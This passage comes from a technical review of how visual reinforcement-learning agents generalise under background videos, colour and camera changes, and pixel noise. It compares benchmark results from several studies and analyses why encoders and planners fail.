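- **Camera:** at setting β, the camera can swing or roll by up to 90β degrees, and its distance from the robot can vary between 1 − 0.5β and 1 + 1.5β times the usual distance.
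- **Colour:** the red, green and blue values of every object each shift by up to β.
- **Background:** the sky becomes a mixture of the original sky, with weight 1 − β, and a frame from one of 60 videos, with weight β.

Without disturbances, the four methods that train on randomly cropped images had average scores between 801 and 836. The best methods' half-points were 0.2 for the camera, 0.6 for colour and below 0.1 for the background. At a weight of 0.1, the video is only faintly visible over the usual sky. The agents therefore coped better with a robot in quite different colours than with a faint video behind it.

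Disturbances that stayed fixed for the whole episode lowered scores about as much as those that changed from frame to frame. This suggests that an unfamiliar appearance causes most of the harm by itself, even though an agent that works out velocity from successive frames could mistake movement in the background for movement of the body. For backgrounds, though, scores fall at such low levels of disturbance that any difference between fixed and moving ones would be hard to see.

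### Results by task

The DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark uses full-strength videos. In its easy video test, Hansen and Wang replace only the sky. In the hard one they replace everything around the robot, including the floor. Their colour tests recolour the background, the floor and the robot. These are the average returns of RAD, which is SAC trained on randomly cropped images:

| Task | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Video, easy | Video, hard |
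|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 636 | 400 | 606 | 56 |
| walker-stand | 807 | 644 | 745 | 231 |
| cartpole-swingup | 763 | 590 | 373 | 110 |
| ball-in-cup-catch | 727 | 541 | 481 | – |
| finger-spin | 789 | 667 | 400 | – |

A return of 56 on walker-walk is barely above the return of about 40 from random actions. The order of difficulty also depends on the task. Hard colour changes hurt performance more than an easy video background does on the two walker tasks, but less on the other three.

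The hard video test adds a distraction and also removes cues the agent had learned to use. In the walking tasks the camera follows the body, so the floor's apparent motion indicates the speed that the reward depends on. Stone and colleagues kept the floor opaque in those tasks because they considered it relevant. Hansen and Wang also found that their baseline agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may be correlated with the reward but need not be present in the test. The drop from 606 to 56 therefore reflects both the unfamiliar picture and the lost cues.

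In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap for SAC without cropping. SAC's average score over six tasks was 563 with the easy videos and 175 with the hard ones. On cartpole-balance, where the pole starts near upright, its score fell from 924 to 314. The hard test also draws on 100 videos instead of 10, but the agents trained with none of them, so the missing floor is probably the more important difference.

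Scores for the same method can vary a lot between papers. On cartpole-swingup with easy videos, RAD scored 373 in Hansen and Wang's experiments and 658 in those of Grooten and colleagues, although both teams trained five agents per method for 500,000 steps. SODA, Hansen and Wang's own method, scored 758 in their experiments but only 215 in the other team's. Small differences between scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

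The results of the two benchmarks are also hard to reconcile. A faint video halved the scores in Stone and colleagues' 2021 sweep, while RAD still earned 606 on walker-walk in Hansen and Wang's benchmark with a full-strength video in the sky. Stone and colleagues made the floor partly or wholly transparent in four of their six tasks, so the video covered more of the image. Their encoder also had four convolutional layers, compared with eleven in Hansen and Wang's. Either difference could contribute to the gap, but neither study isolates the cause.

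Robot arms show the same weakness. Hansen and Wang trained a simulated arm to push a cube onto a target, then tested it with changes to the camera, lighting and textures as well as to the colours or background. SAC's return fell from 14.5 in the training scene to 7.2 with random colours and 0.9 with video backgrounds.

In RL-ViGen, Yuan and colleagues extend this kind of test to driving, indoor navigation, robot arms and robot hands. None of their eight methods did best throughout:

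- PIE-G, which uses an encoder pre-trained on ordinary photographs, did best at indoor navigation and also did well with robot hands.
- SRM, which trains on images with some spatial frequencies masked out, did best at driving, where darkness and rain alter the fine detail in the image.
- SGQN, which learns which pixels matter for its decisions, coped best with large camera changes. It did poorly in first-person views, where the agent's own body is not in the picture.

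A high score in training did not ensure a high score in the altered scenes. DrQ generalised to some extent in the driving simulator, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that it was drawing its actions from the same distribution whatever the image showed. If so, a change in the weather would not affect its actions, because it was not responding to the road or anything else in the image.

### Seven kinds of change in 2026

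Researchers still use these tests. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) evaluates its method on Hansen and Wang's benchmark, for instance. The broadest recent comparison on the Control Suite comes from Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, who follow the RL-ViGen protocol. They trained ten agents per method on six tasks and tested them with seven kinds of change:

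| Change | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Body colour | Random colour | Random colour from a different range |
| Background colour | Random colour | Random colour from a different range |
| Background video | Video in the sky | Video everywhere except the body |
| Camera position | Aim shifted by up to 0.08 along each axis | Up to 0.15 |
| Light position | Direction varies around 30 degrees | Varies around 60 degrees |
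| Light colour | Random colour | Random colour from a different range |
| Moving light | Circles the body every 400 steps | Every 200 steps |

Park and colleagues tested TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. On a normalised scale, where scores near 1 are excellent, it scored about 0.32 with hard background colours, 0.32 with hard light colours and 0.05 with hard background videos. The other scores are plotted as curves, which show that DreamerV3, another agent that learns a model, also did much worse with these three changes and with hard camera shifts. Recolouring can therefore do serious damage even without adding new shapes or movement to the image.

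A hard background video need not be fatal. SimGRL, which blends unrelated pictures into its training images, still scored about 0.79. (As with SODA, its encoder had therefore processed other backgrounds before the test.)

Camera rotation remains an unsolved problem. Park and colleagues separately tested Stone and colleagues' type of camera movement at settings of 0.3 and 0.8, and no method kept reliable control. Both settings exceed the 0.2 at which the best agents of 2021 lost half their score. Learning to ignore the background can't solve this problem, because rotating the view also changes the robot's shape and position in the image, and in some tasks moves the robot out of the picture.

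### From a new background to a wrong action

Stone and colleagues point out that in the standard Control Suite, every change in the image comes from a change in a task-relevant part of the state. Training therefore doesn't reward an encoder for separating relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

A two-pixel example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that an encoder computes one number,

z = wx + vy + c,

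where x is the brightness of a pixel that the robot's leg crosses, y is the brightness of a pixel in the sky, and w, v and c are learned. In training, the sky pixel is always 0.5. An encoder with v = 0.4 and c = 0 then gives exactly the same output for every training image as one with v = 0 and c = 0.2, so the reward can't favour either. If the sky pixel changes to 0.9 in the test, the second encoder is unaffected, but the first encoder's output shifts by 0.16.

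Over a whole image, such shifts add up. Suppose that 5,000 sky pixels have leftover weights of typical size ω with random signs, and that each pixel changes independently by a typical amount δ. The total shift then has a typical size of

ωδ × √5,000 ≈ 71ωδ.

When the video is blended in at a weight of 0.1, the shift is still about 7ωδ, seven times the typical shift from a full-strength change in one pixel. This may be why such a faint video does so much damage. Neighbouring pixels in real videos change together, which can make the total shift larger or smaller.

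Grooten and colleagues give a formal definition of what the encoder should ignore. A pixel p is a distraction in a given state if changing it never alters the optimal policy π* or the optimal value function Q*, which implies

∂π*/∂p = 0 and ∂Q*/∂p = 0.

These equations describe an ideal agent. Training on a fixed background does not impose them on a real one, because that pixel never varies. (The definition also has a flaw. It changes one pixel at a time, so taken literally it counts most of the robot's own pixels as distractions, since altering a single pixel can't hide a leg. It would need to apply to groups of pixels.)

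Real image encoders slide the same small filters over the entire image instead of using a separate first-layer weight for every pixel, so a filter that has learned to detect the edge of a leg will also respond to a branch or a window frame in the background. When the training background is a plain sky, the later layers receive only weak, nearly uniform responses from that part of the image. A street scene produces strong responses there, which can push the encoder's output outside the range it covered in training.

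The actor then has to choose an action from a representation unlike any it trained on. It never had rewards to correct its output for such representations, so it may act as though the walker were leaning backwards when the walker is upright. This action can push the walker into an unusual posture. The next image then shows an unfamiliar posture as well as an unfamiliar background, and the errors can build on each other.

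In an experiment by Grooten and colleagues, agents had to use a camera on the tip of a real robot arm to find a red circle on a monitor and move the arm close to it. The agents trained with a plain screen and were tested with videos playing behind the circle. Average reward per step in the last tenth of each episode fell from 1.38 with the plain screen to 0.32 with the videos for SAC, and from 1.32 to 0.24 for RAD. The agents also received the arm's exact joint angles and velocities, which the videos could not affect, but they needed the camera to locate the circle. All of the agents moved the arm more slowly in front of the videos. Grooten and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar images made the agents' actions inconsistent from one step to the next.

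Two other results support the first part of the account, that the encoder never learned what to discard. On the hard video test, some agents got worse the longer they trained in the clean scene, as one would expect if they were relying more and more on details of that scene. Showing the encoder other pictures during training also helps. SVEA, which blends photographs into some of its training images, averaged 481 on the hard videos, compared with 175 for SAC.

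### When the agent plans with its own predictions

Park and colleagues argue that a new background is worse for agents that learn a model of their environment, because errors arise in both the encoder and the model. The encoder turns the image with the new background into a wrong representation. The model then predicts the next representation from that one, the one after from its own prediction, and so on.

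TD-MPC2 is the clearest case. It encodes the current image as z₀ and considers hundreds of possible action sequences. For each sequence, it predicts the representations that would follow:

z₁ = d(z₀, a₀), z₂ = d(z₁, a₁), z₃ = d(z₂, a₂).

Here d is the learned model. The agent scores each action sequence using predicted rewards and values, improves the best sequences over several rounds, and carries out only the first action of the highest-scoring one. At the next step it encodes a new image and plans again.

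If the encoder's output is wrong by e₀ and the model multiplies an error by L at each predicted step, the error after h steps is

eₕ = Lʰ · e₀.

After three steps, the error is 3.4 times as large with L = 1.5 and about half as large with L = 0.8. Feeding predictions back into the model therefore makes errors grow only if the model amplifies them, which it may well do on representations outside the range it trained on.

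Three features of TD-MPC2 limit the harm from a new background. It plans only three steps ahead by default, so errors have little time to grow. It reuses the remaining actions of each plan as a first guess for the next, but predicts their results from a new image, so errors in the predicted representations don't accumulate from plan to plan. It also starts all candidate action sequences from the same wrong representation, so an error that lowers all their scores equally would not change which one scores highest.

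DreamerV3 also learns a model, but it uses imagined sequences only in training. During testing, its actor chooses each action directly from the agent's current internal state. That state includes a memory, which the agent updates at every real step from its previous state and action. A misread image can therefore affect later actions too, but the memory carries the error from one real step to the next, rather than a plan carrying it through imagined steps.

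A model-free agent has no planning model and, in most of these tests, no memory. According to Park and colleagues, encoder errors affect only its single-step predictions. That is true inside the network, but actions also move the agent's body, so errors can accumulate through that movement in any of these agents.

### Does the evidence support compounding errors?

Park and colleagues ran each agent's model forward from clean and disturbed versions of the same walker-walk images and plotted the predicted representations in two dimensions. When the background colour, background video or light colour changed, TD-MPC2's starting representations were already scattered. Its predicted paths then moved apart, and its returns fell.

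The scattered starting points are good evidence that the encoder misreads the images, but the plots are weaker evidence that the error grows with each prediction. Park and colleagues made them with UMAP, which keeps close neighbours close but does not preserve distances faithfully. A gap that looks twice as wide may not mean the error is twice as large, and the paper gives no measured distances. One could test for growth by measuring the distance between the clean and disturbed representations at each predicted step and dividing it by the typical distance between unrelated states, much as in the denoising factor.

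A variant of their own method gives more specific support. They trained TD-MPC2 to give ordinary and altered images similar representations, but did not train the model to make consistent predictions from them. The starting points partly overlapped, but the predicted paths still diverged. Some error therefore seems to arise or grow in the model, although these plots have the same limitation.

The other evidence is the agents' returns. If compounding errors matter a great deal, TD-MPC2 should do clearly worse than a comparable model-free agent. DrQ-v2 is the most suitable one in the study, because neither agent was designed to cope with new backgrounds. These are the average returns over all seven changes and both difficulty levels:

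| Task | DrQ-v2 (model-free) | TD-MPC2 (plans) | DreamerV3 (learns a model, does not plan in the test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 732 | 642 | 796 |
| walker-stand | 754 | 737 | 892 |
| cheetah-run | 379 | 318 | 364 |
| cartpole-swingup | 668 | 631 | 734 |
| reacher-easy | 502 | 622 | 759 |
| finger-spin | 722 | 644 | 268 |
| Average | 626 | 599 | 635 |

TD-MPC2 has the lowest average, as the account predicts, and its 95% confidence interval doesn't overlap with DrQ-v2's. But the difference is only 27 points, or about 4%, and TD-MPC2 does much better than DrQ-v2 on reacher-easy. DreamerV3 has the highest average, despite a very low score on finger-spin, so learning a model isn't enough to make an agent unusually fragile. DreamerV3's result is consistent with planning at test time being the problem, but it also differs from TD-MPC2 in its encoder, memory and training objective.

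These are raw returns, so they don't show how much performance each agent lost. This omission matters more on Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where TD-MPC2 and DrQ-v2 averaged 40 and 41 under visual changes. TD-MPC2 had learned the undisturbed tasks faster and reached higher returns on them, so it must have lost a larger share of its performance. That larger loss supports Park and colleagues' argument more strongly than the similar scores alone would, but it doesn't show that planning was the cause.

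The hard video tests, by contrast, suggest that compounding prediction errors explain little of the collapse. TD-MPC2, which plans using its own predictions, scored about 0.05. But Hansen and Wang's model-free RAD agents, which make no internal predictions that could compound, also collapsed when a video replaced everything around the robot, scoring 56 on walker-walk and 110 on cartpole-swingup. Encoder errors, together with the loss of the floor and shadows, can therefore account for most of a collapse of this size.

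Changing how far ahead the agent plans would be a more decisive test. If errors compound during planning, a TD-MPC2 agent trained on clean images should lose more performance in front of a new background when it plans ten steps ahead than when it plans one. Park and colleagues compared plans of three, five and ten steps, but only for their own method, which they designed to resist such errors. They also report its learning curves, not how much performance it lost in front of new backgrounds. Longer plans slowed learning, which they attribute to accumulating prediction errors, but the agents eventually reached similar returns.

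## Does training with moving backgrounds or pixel noise solve the problem?

When an agent has trained only in front of a plain sky, its performance tends to collapse if a video appears behind the robot. Training with video backgrounds usually prevents this for the videos used in training. How well the agent handles new videos depends on how varied the training videos are and whether they are in colour.

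### Six backgrounds compared

The pixel-based half of the study by Luo and colleagues covers 14 Control Suite tasks, with five training seeds for each combination of method, task and background. The robot, physics and reward stay the same, while the background takes one of six forms: the usual clean scene, a still image in grey or colour, a video in grey or colour, or pixel noise with σ = 1.

All the background images and videos come from ten-second clips labeled "driving car" in a public video collection. The still-image background is a single frame used for the whole training run, while the video background loops through about 1,000 frames from four or five clips.

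These are the average returns in the same-noise tests, calculated from the per-task results:

| Method | Clean | Grey image | Colour image | Grey video | Colour video | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 600 | 597 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 607 | 623 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 424 | 444 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 527 | 543 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
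| MICo | 707 | 644 | 675 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 676 | 706 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 595 | 625 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

SAC loses only 3% of its clean return with grey video backgrounds and DeepMDP loses 5%, while with pixel noise they lose 26% and 24%. Luo and colleagues were surprised that pixel noise was the hardest background, but it isn't the hardest for every method. RAP does as badly with colour video as with noise, and DBC does much worse with either kind of video than with noise.

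Repetition may explain why most methods handle video more easily than pixel noise. Over two million steps, each of the 1,000 video frames appears hundreds of times behind a robot in different postures, so the network has many chances to learn that the frame is unrelated to the reward. Frames of pixel noise never repeat, so the network has to learn a filter that works for all of them.

### What the averages hide

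SAC's results on individual tasks are much less orderly than its averages:

| Task | Clean | Grey image | Colour image | Grey video | Colour video | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole-balance | 995 | 986 | 984 | 977 | 980 | 975 |
| cartpole-swingup | 855 | 856 | 850 | 855 | 848 | 656 |
| cartpole-swingup-sparse | 768 | 615 | 611 | 651 | 706 | 0 |
| walker-walk | 786 | 640 | 702 | 650 | 685 | 609 |
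| cheetah-run | 577 | 377 | 364 | 360 | 348 | 307 |
| reacher-easy | 606 | 589 | 681 | 314 | 262 | 275 |
| point-mass-easy | 327 | 179 | 175 | 884 | 888 | 6 |

In point-mass-easy, the agent pushes a small ball to a target. SAC's clean return of 327 has a 95% confidence interval of ±556, which is what two runs at about 816 and three at zero would produce. With grey video, the interval is ±23, so all five runs must have learned the task. It is hard to say whether the video helped or the clean runs were unlucky. Either way, this task hides much of the damage on the other tasks. Without it, grey video lowers SAC's return by 9% instead of 3%, and DeepMDP's by 8% instead of 5%.

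Grey video does the most harm on tasks that are already difficult. SAC's score drops 38% on cheetah-run. DeepMDP's score falls from 503 to 176 on walker-run and from 208 to 17 on hopper-hop. On cartpole-balance, neither method loses more than 2%.

The damage from pixel noise is also concentrated in certain tasks. In point-mass-easy, the background takes up 99.7% of the image, which leaves about 21 of 7,056 pixels for everything relevant to the task, and five of the seven methods score 6 or less. The size of the robot can't fully explain the damage, because all four cartpole tasks have the same proportion of background (98.3%), yet with pixel noise SAC scores 975 on balance, 985 on balance with sparse rewards, 656 on swing-up and zero on swing-up with sparse rewards.

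On sparse swing-up, the noise probably stops SAC from ever finding the reward, as strong irrelevant noise seemed to do in the state-based tests.

Without point-mass-easy and sparse swing-up, SAC's average is only 40 points lower with pixel noise than with colour video, compared with 148 points lower over all 14 tasks, and DeepMDP does slightly better with pixel noise (596) than with colour video (574).

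Small differences between these scores mean little, because many of them average runs that learned the task with runs that failed. Some may also average fewer than five runs. DeepMDP scored 250 ± 1,074 on sparse swing-up with pixel noise. That margin is too wide for five runs with returns between 0 and 1,000, but it fits three runs that scored 0, 0 and about 749.

### From familiar videos to new ones

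Luo and colleagues also ran new-noise tests with the four image and video backgrounds. They trained agents on 817 clips and tested them on 90 others. Pixel noise needs no such test because it is new in every frame. They report the new-noise returns only as curves, but the main patterns are clear.

All seven methods performed poorly when they were trained with one still background image and tested with another. A single unchanging photograph looks more realistic than a plain sky, but neither teaches an agent to ignore the background.

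Training with video worked better. Even SAC, which has no special mechanism for filtering out backgrounds, lost little return when unfamiliar grey videos replaced the ones from training. The drop in return was much larger with colour videos.

Colour may matter because it gives the agent a shortcut. The suite's robots are tan by default, so their pixels have more red than blue, whereas a grey pixel has equal amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose a filter in the encoder's first layer computes

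red − blue.

The filter outputs zero for every grey pixel, however bright, and a value above zero for a tan one. It would therefore erase any grey video, including one the agent has never seen, and leave the robot visible. It fails with colour video because a brown wall or a red car would also produce a nonzero output.

This explanation is an inference, but making the robot grey as well could test it. If agents rely on the difference in colour, their returns on unfamiliar grey videos should fall. They don't need that difference when the videos are familiar, since SAC's same-noise average is 645 with colour video and 654 with grey.

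The test clips are new to the agent, but they show driving, just as the training clips do. A good score on them therefore doesn't measure how well the agent would perform in front of a different kind of background, such as a crowd or a forest.

### How many videos, and do they need to move?

As Stone and colleagues increased the number of training videos to 60, scores on unfamiliar videos rose and then levelled off. Scores on the training videos fell because the agents had to handle more backgrounds.

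The levelling off might be due to limits of the methods or to too little training. With 60 videos, 500,000 training steps leave only about 8,300 per video. Increasing the training time with the number of videos would help distinguish the two explanations.

Stone and colleagues also compared moving videos with still frames. They give the share of the clean return that each method kept when it trained and was tested with four or eight videos:

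| Method | 4 videos, still frames | 4 videos, moving | 8 videos, still frames | 8 videos, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+RAD | 41% | 75% | 46% | 81% |
| SAC+DrQ | 41% | 63% | 42% | 76% |
| QT-Opt+RAD | 60% | 87% | 54% | 83% |
| QT-Opt+DrQ | 59% | 83% | 54% | 79% |

(RAD trains on one random crop of each image, while DrQ averages over two.)

With moving backgrounds, every method kept 22 to 35 percentage points more of its return. Scores dropped less regularly as the number of videos increased. Going from four to eight moving videos lowered both QT-Opt scores but raised both SAC scores.

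Stone and colleagues suggest that moving backgrounds help because the agent sees a different background in every frame instead of every episode. In 500,000 steps, at 1,000 steps per episode, an agent with still backgrounds trains with at most 500 different pictures. Because a still picture stays the same for a whole episode, the critic could also come to associate it with how well that episode happened to go, which is harder when the background keeps changing.

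The two studies define "still background" differently. Stone and colleagues choose a new frame for each episode, while Luo and colleagues keep one frame for the entire run. That probably explains why still backgrounds reduced SAC's return by only 11% in Luo's study but reduced SAC+RAD's by more than half in Stone's. An agent can easily get used to a single picture, but it learns nothing about other pictures from it.

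Motion does not help with every kind of disturbance. In Stone and colleagues' figures for the easy and medium settings, agents scored lower with moving cameras than with fixed ones, although the paper's text says the opposite. At the easy setting, agents kept 79% to 91% of their return with a fixed camera and 72% to 84% with a moving one. At the medium setting, they kept 55% to 61% with a fixed camera and 45% to 54% with a moving one. A moving background gives the agent more examples of something it can ignore, but a moving camera keeps changing how the robot itself looks.

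Even so, training with videos helped a great deal. Without it, even a faint video halved the agents' scores. Training with colour changes brought little improvement.

### Why was video worse than noise on Atari?

Zhang and colleagues had earlier found the opposite order of difficulty. They put driving videos behind 16 Atari games, most of which had black backgrounds, and trained the algorithms PPO, A2C, ACKTR and DQN on them. Agents failed completely in some games and performed only slightly worse in others.

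To test whether any unpredictable background would do the same damage, Zhang and colleagues replaced the videos with Gaussian noise in four of the games. They report that returns were highest with the black background, lower with noise and lowest with video. In Amidar, a maze game, PPO and ACKTR did almost as well with noise as with a black background, but their scores dropped sharply with video. Beamrider, a shooting game, does not fit this order well, because every algorithm failed with both noise and video.

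These were same-noise tests, like those in the table of six backgrounds. Both studies even used driving clips from the same video collection, so the type of footage can't explain the conflict. But almost everything else was different:

| | Atari, 2018 | Control Suite, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A choice from a short list | Continuous joint or motor commands |
| Algorithms | PPO, A2C, ACKTR, DQN | SAC and six methods built on it |
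| Training videos | 840 | Four or five per run |
| Agent's input | Four grey frames | Three colour frames |
| Where the background goes | Wherever the game's image is pure black | Everywhere except the robot |
| Normalisation in the encoder | None listed | Layer normalisation |

The number of videos is probably the most important difference. An agent can get used to a few clips much more easily than to 840. Stone and colleagues showed that scores on the training videos fall as the number of videos grows. They used at most 60 videos and tested only on the Control Suite, but the trend fits this explanation. Adding videos makes the video test harder, while pixel noise already differs in every frame. With enough videos, the video test could therefore become harder than the pixel noise test.

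The algorithm matters too, and the results of Luo and colleagues provide some evidence for this. DBC scored 288 with grey video, 259 with colour video and 384 with pixel noise, the same order as on Atari. The other methods used the same tasks, backgrounds and base algorithm, so changing the training objectives is enough to reverse the order. But all four algorithms in the Atari study had trouble with video, so that result doesn't depend on any one algorithm.

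Image processing may have made the Atari noise milder than it looks. Zhang and colleagues shrank each game frame to 84 by 84 pixels and converted it to grey. They found the background by looking for pixels with red, green and blue values of zero, which suggests that they inserted the noise before this processing. An Atari frame has 210 by 160 pixels, so each pixel of the smaller frame covers about 4.8 original ones. If shrinking averages those pixels, it divides the standard deviation of independent noise by

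√4.8 ≈ 2.2.

Converting to grey averages the three colour channels with weights of about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. If the noise in each channel is independent, this multiplies its standard deviation by another

√(0.30² + 0.59² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.67.

Together, the two steps would leave about 31% of the original noise. They would barely weaken a video, because its neighbouring pixels are usually similar and averaging them changes little. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by adding the noise after processing.

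The conversion to grey also removes any colour difference between the game and the video. The Control Suite agents could use that difference when the background was grey. Losing it can't explain much by itself, since SAC handled familiar videos almost as well when they were in colour.

Replacing black pixels may also remove information the agent needs, because the video covers any black parts of game objects. Pixel noise would cover the same parts, so this loss could explain why both backgrounds hurt performance on Atari, but not why video hurt more.

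Normalisation has been only partly tested. Luo and colleagues report that removing layer normalisation from their image encoders greatly reduced the performance of all methods, but they don't say whether it changed how the backgrounds ranked. Neither study compares discrete and continuous actions under the same backgrounds, and Luo and colleagues leave discrete control to future work.

Training SAC on the Control Suite with 840 videos instead of five, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the conflict comes from the number of videos.

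### Learning from recordings

All of these agents had to discover good behaviour and learn to ignore the background at the same time. Learning from recorded data removes the need to discover good behaviour. Ortiz and colleagues built DMC-VB for this purpose. For each dataset, a trained controller acts in the environment for a million steps while the software records images, true states, actions and rewards. A new agent then learns from the recordings without acting in the environment itself.

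The simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which the agent learns to produce the recorded action a from the recorded image o. It minimises the squared error

‖π(φ(o)) − a‖²,

where φ is the encoder and π the policy. Every image comes with an action to copy, so the encoder gets much more direct guidance than a reward would provide.

Ortiz and colleagues recorded walker-walk, cheetah-run and humanoid-walk with no distractions, static distractions and dynamic distractions. The backgrounds are computer-generated images or videos of falling objects. The test uses new distractions of the same kind, so it is a new-noise test. The scores are slightly inflated because they evaluated each agent every 20,000 training steps and reported the best result.

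Behavioural cloning was the best method overall. It kept returns high despite the distractions on the walker, and on cheetah-run with recordings of a half-trained controller. An offline reinforcement learning method, which also uses the recorded rewards, never did better than cloning.

Training the encoder separately beforehand didn't help either. The best of these methods learned to work out which action led from one image to the next, and it only matched plain cloning on the three locomotion tasks. Others did worse, including one that learned to reconstruct the image and one that used DINO, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. (The comparison may be unfair to DINO. Ortiz and colleagues padded their 64-by-64 images to the 224-by-224 size it requires, so the scene filled only 8% of its input.)

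To find out what the encoders had kept, Ortiz and colleagues froze them and trained one decoder to recover the image and another to recover the true state. The state was easy to recover from the encoders trained by cloning, but the image was not, and the reconstructed images lacked the background objects and the robot's unusual colours. The encoder trained to reconstruct images kept the scenery but made the state harder to recover, and policies built on it did worse.

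Training on recordings doesn't solve the problem completely. Without distractions, policies that learned from images did almost as well as policies that learned from true states, but with dynamic distractions the gap was large. Because these agents never had to find the reward themselves, failed exploration can't explain the gap. The moving camera in the dynamic setting might explain much of it.

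Varied robot behaviour in the training data matters as well as varied backgrounds. On many tasks, distractions did more damage to agents that learned from recordings of an expert than to agents that learned from recordings of a half-trained controller. Ortiz and colleagues think this is because the half-trained controller visits more states, so an agent that misreads an image and stumbles is more likely to end up in a posture it knows from the recordings.

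Recordings from weaker controllers can also help when expert ones are scarce. With only 20 expert episodes, agents did better if their encoder was first trained on a large set of these weaker recordings, especially when there were distractions. Adding the weaker recordings to the expert ones for behaviour cloning made the results worse, because the agent copied the bad behaviour too. But an encoder can still learn from the images to tell the robot from its background.

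### What can the grey-video test still show?

Many researchers have tested new methods by training agents with grey videos in the background and reporting the return on unseen grey videos. Luo and colleagues question whether this setting requires the special objectives that researchers have often used it to promote, since plain SAC does well in it.

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues raised similar doubts in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021). They trained a simple baseline on tasks with distracting backgrounds, and it learned useful representations without a behavioural metric, altered copies of the images, a model of the world or contrastive learning (training an encoder by comparing related and unrelated images). They called for additional measures when evaluating algorithms on benchmark tasks.

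RAP, nominally a method that learns a behavioural metric, has the highest average with grey video (726), but metric learning may not explain that score. Luo and colleagues note that one weight in RAP's published settings is so small (10⁻⁶) that it almost disables metric learning. RAP also uses a lower learning rate, and its representation is twice as large as in most of the other methods.

RAP's lead also depends on one task. On reacher-easy, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, RAP scores at least 930 with every background, and no other method scores above 681 with any of them. Without that task, MICo beats RAP 747 to 707 with grey video backgrounds.

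A single return on unseen videos also doesn't show whether an agent failed to generalise or never learned the task with videos. DBC scored zero on sparse cartpole swing-up even with the videos it was trained on, so a score of zero on new videos couldn't be used to judge how well it generalises. Reporting returns without noise, with the training noise and with new noise would distinguish these cases.

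Grey video backgrounds are still useful for catching serious problems. They reduced DBC's average return by 44% and SAC's by 3%, so something about DBC's training objectives works badly with these videos. They are much less useful for showing that a new method filters backgrounds better than SAC, because SAC has little left to gain on many tasks. Running and hopping tasks leave more room for improvement, and colour videos would at least rule out filters that work only because the background is grey.

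## Does robustness to one kind of noise carry over to another?

An agent that has learned to ignore videos playing behind the robot may still fail when the camera moves or the joint readings become noisy. Outside the laboratory, a robot is likely to face several of these changes at once, but most tests apply only one kind at a time. Their results would still be a good guide to performance under combined changes if the total loss could be calculated from the separate losses by simple arithmetic, or if agents that withstand one disturbance tended to withstand the others.

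### Three disturbances at once

Stone and colleagues checked the arithmetic with same-noise tests. Some of their agents trained with only a moving camera, only changing colours or only new backgrounds, while others trained with all three. If the disturbances acted independently, the retained shares would multiply. For QT-Opt+RAD at the medium setting with everything moving, the calculation is

0.52 (camera) × 0.91 (colour) × 0.83 = 0.39.

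The method's clean return is 820, so it should score about 320 with all three disturbances. It scored 103, a share of 0.13. The same method fell short at the other settings too:

| Setting | Share expected from the product | Share measured |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, fixed | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Easy, moving | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Medium, fixed | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Medium, moving | 0.39 | 0.13 |

At the medium setting, the product predicts that moving disturbances will do less harm than fixed ones, mainly because agents train more successfully with moving backgrounds. When the disturbances are actually combined, the moving ones do more harm.

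The shortfall looks worse when returns are measured from the blind baseline. Stone and colleagues plot the blind score without giving a number, but suppose it is 80. The agent then keeps 47% of its return above that baseline with the camera changes, 90% with the colours and 81% with the backgrounds. If these losses multiplied, it would keep 34% with all three together, but it keeps only (103 − 80) / (820 − 80), or 3%.

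One possible reason is that each disturbance removes a cue the agent needs to cope with the others. The agent can find the robot by its colour when only the background changes, and by its usual place in the image when only the colours change. When both change and the camera also moves, neither cue is reliable. Training time may also matter, since all the agents stopped training after 500,000 steps and the combined task has far more variety to learn.

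Averaging could account for part of the gap. Suppose that camera changes ruin one task and don't affect another, while new backgrounds do the opposite. Each disturbance then has an average share of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but both tasks fail when the two are combined. The product of the averages is wrong here even though multiplying the shares within each task gives the correct result. Stone and colleagues give the separate shares only as averages over six tasks, which isn't enough to rule this out. Some of the gaps are also small. For SAC+RAD at the easy fixed setting, multiplying the shares gives a predicted return of about 200, and the measured return is 182 with a standard error of 24.

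### The best method changes too

The combined tests also reorder the methods:

| Method | Clean | Easy, fixed | Easy, moving | Medium, fixed | Medium, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC+DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt+RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt+DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |
| QT-Opt, no cropping | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |

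On the clean tasks, the four methods with cropping are statistically indistinguishable. With fixed disturbances at the easy setting, both QT-Opt versions score at least 60% more than either SAC version. At the medium fixed setting, SAC+RAD's clean lead of 464 points over plain QT-Opt has shrunk to four. (The last column says little about ranking, because every method there is close to the blind score.)

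The ranking can also depend on whether the agents trained with the disturbance. Stone and colleagues found the SAC-based methods more tolerant of new colours when agents had trained without distractions. But when agents had trained with moving colours at the medium setting, the QT-Opt methods with cropping kept 90% to 91% of their return and the SAC ones only 69% to 71%.

### Five places where something can change

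Wibowo and colleagues object to calling a method "robust to distribution shift" after testing it under one or two disturbances. They want each claim to name the part of the loop that changed. Their taxonomy starts from the joint probability of everything in one step:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

A different mechanism produces each factor, so each of the five parts of the loop is a possible source of shift:

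- **Starting state:** the agent or the scene begins an episode differently.
- **Observation mechanism:** the same state produces different readings or images.
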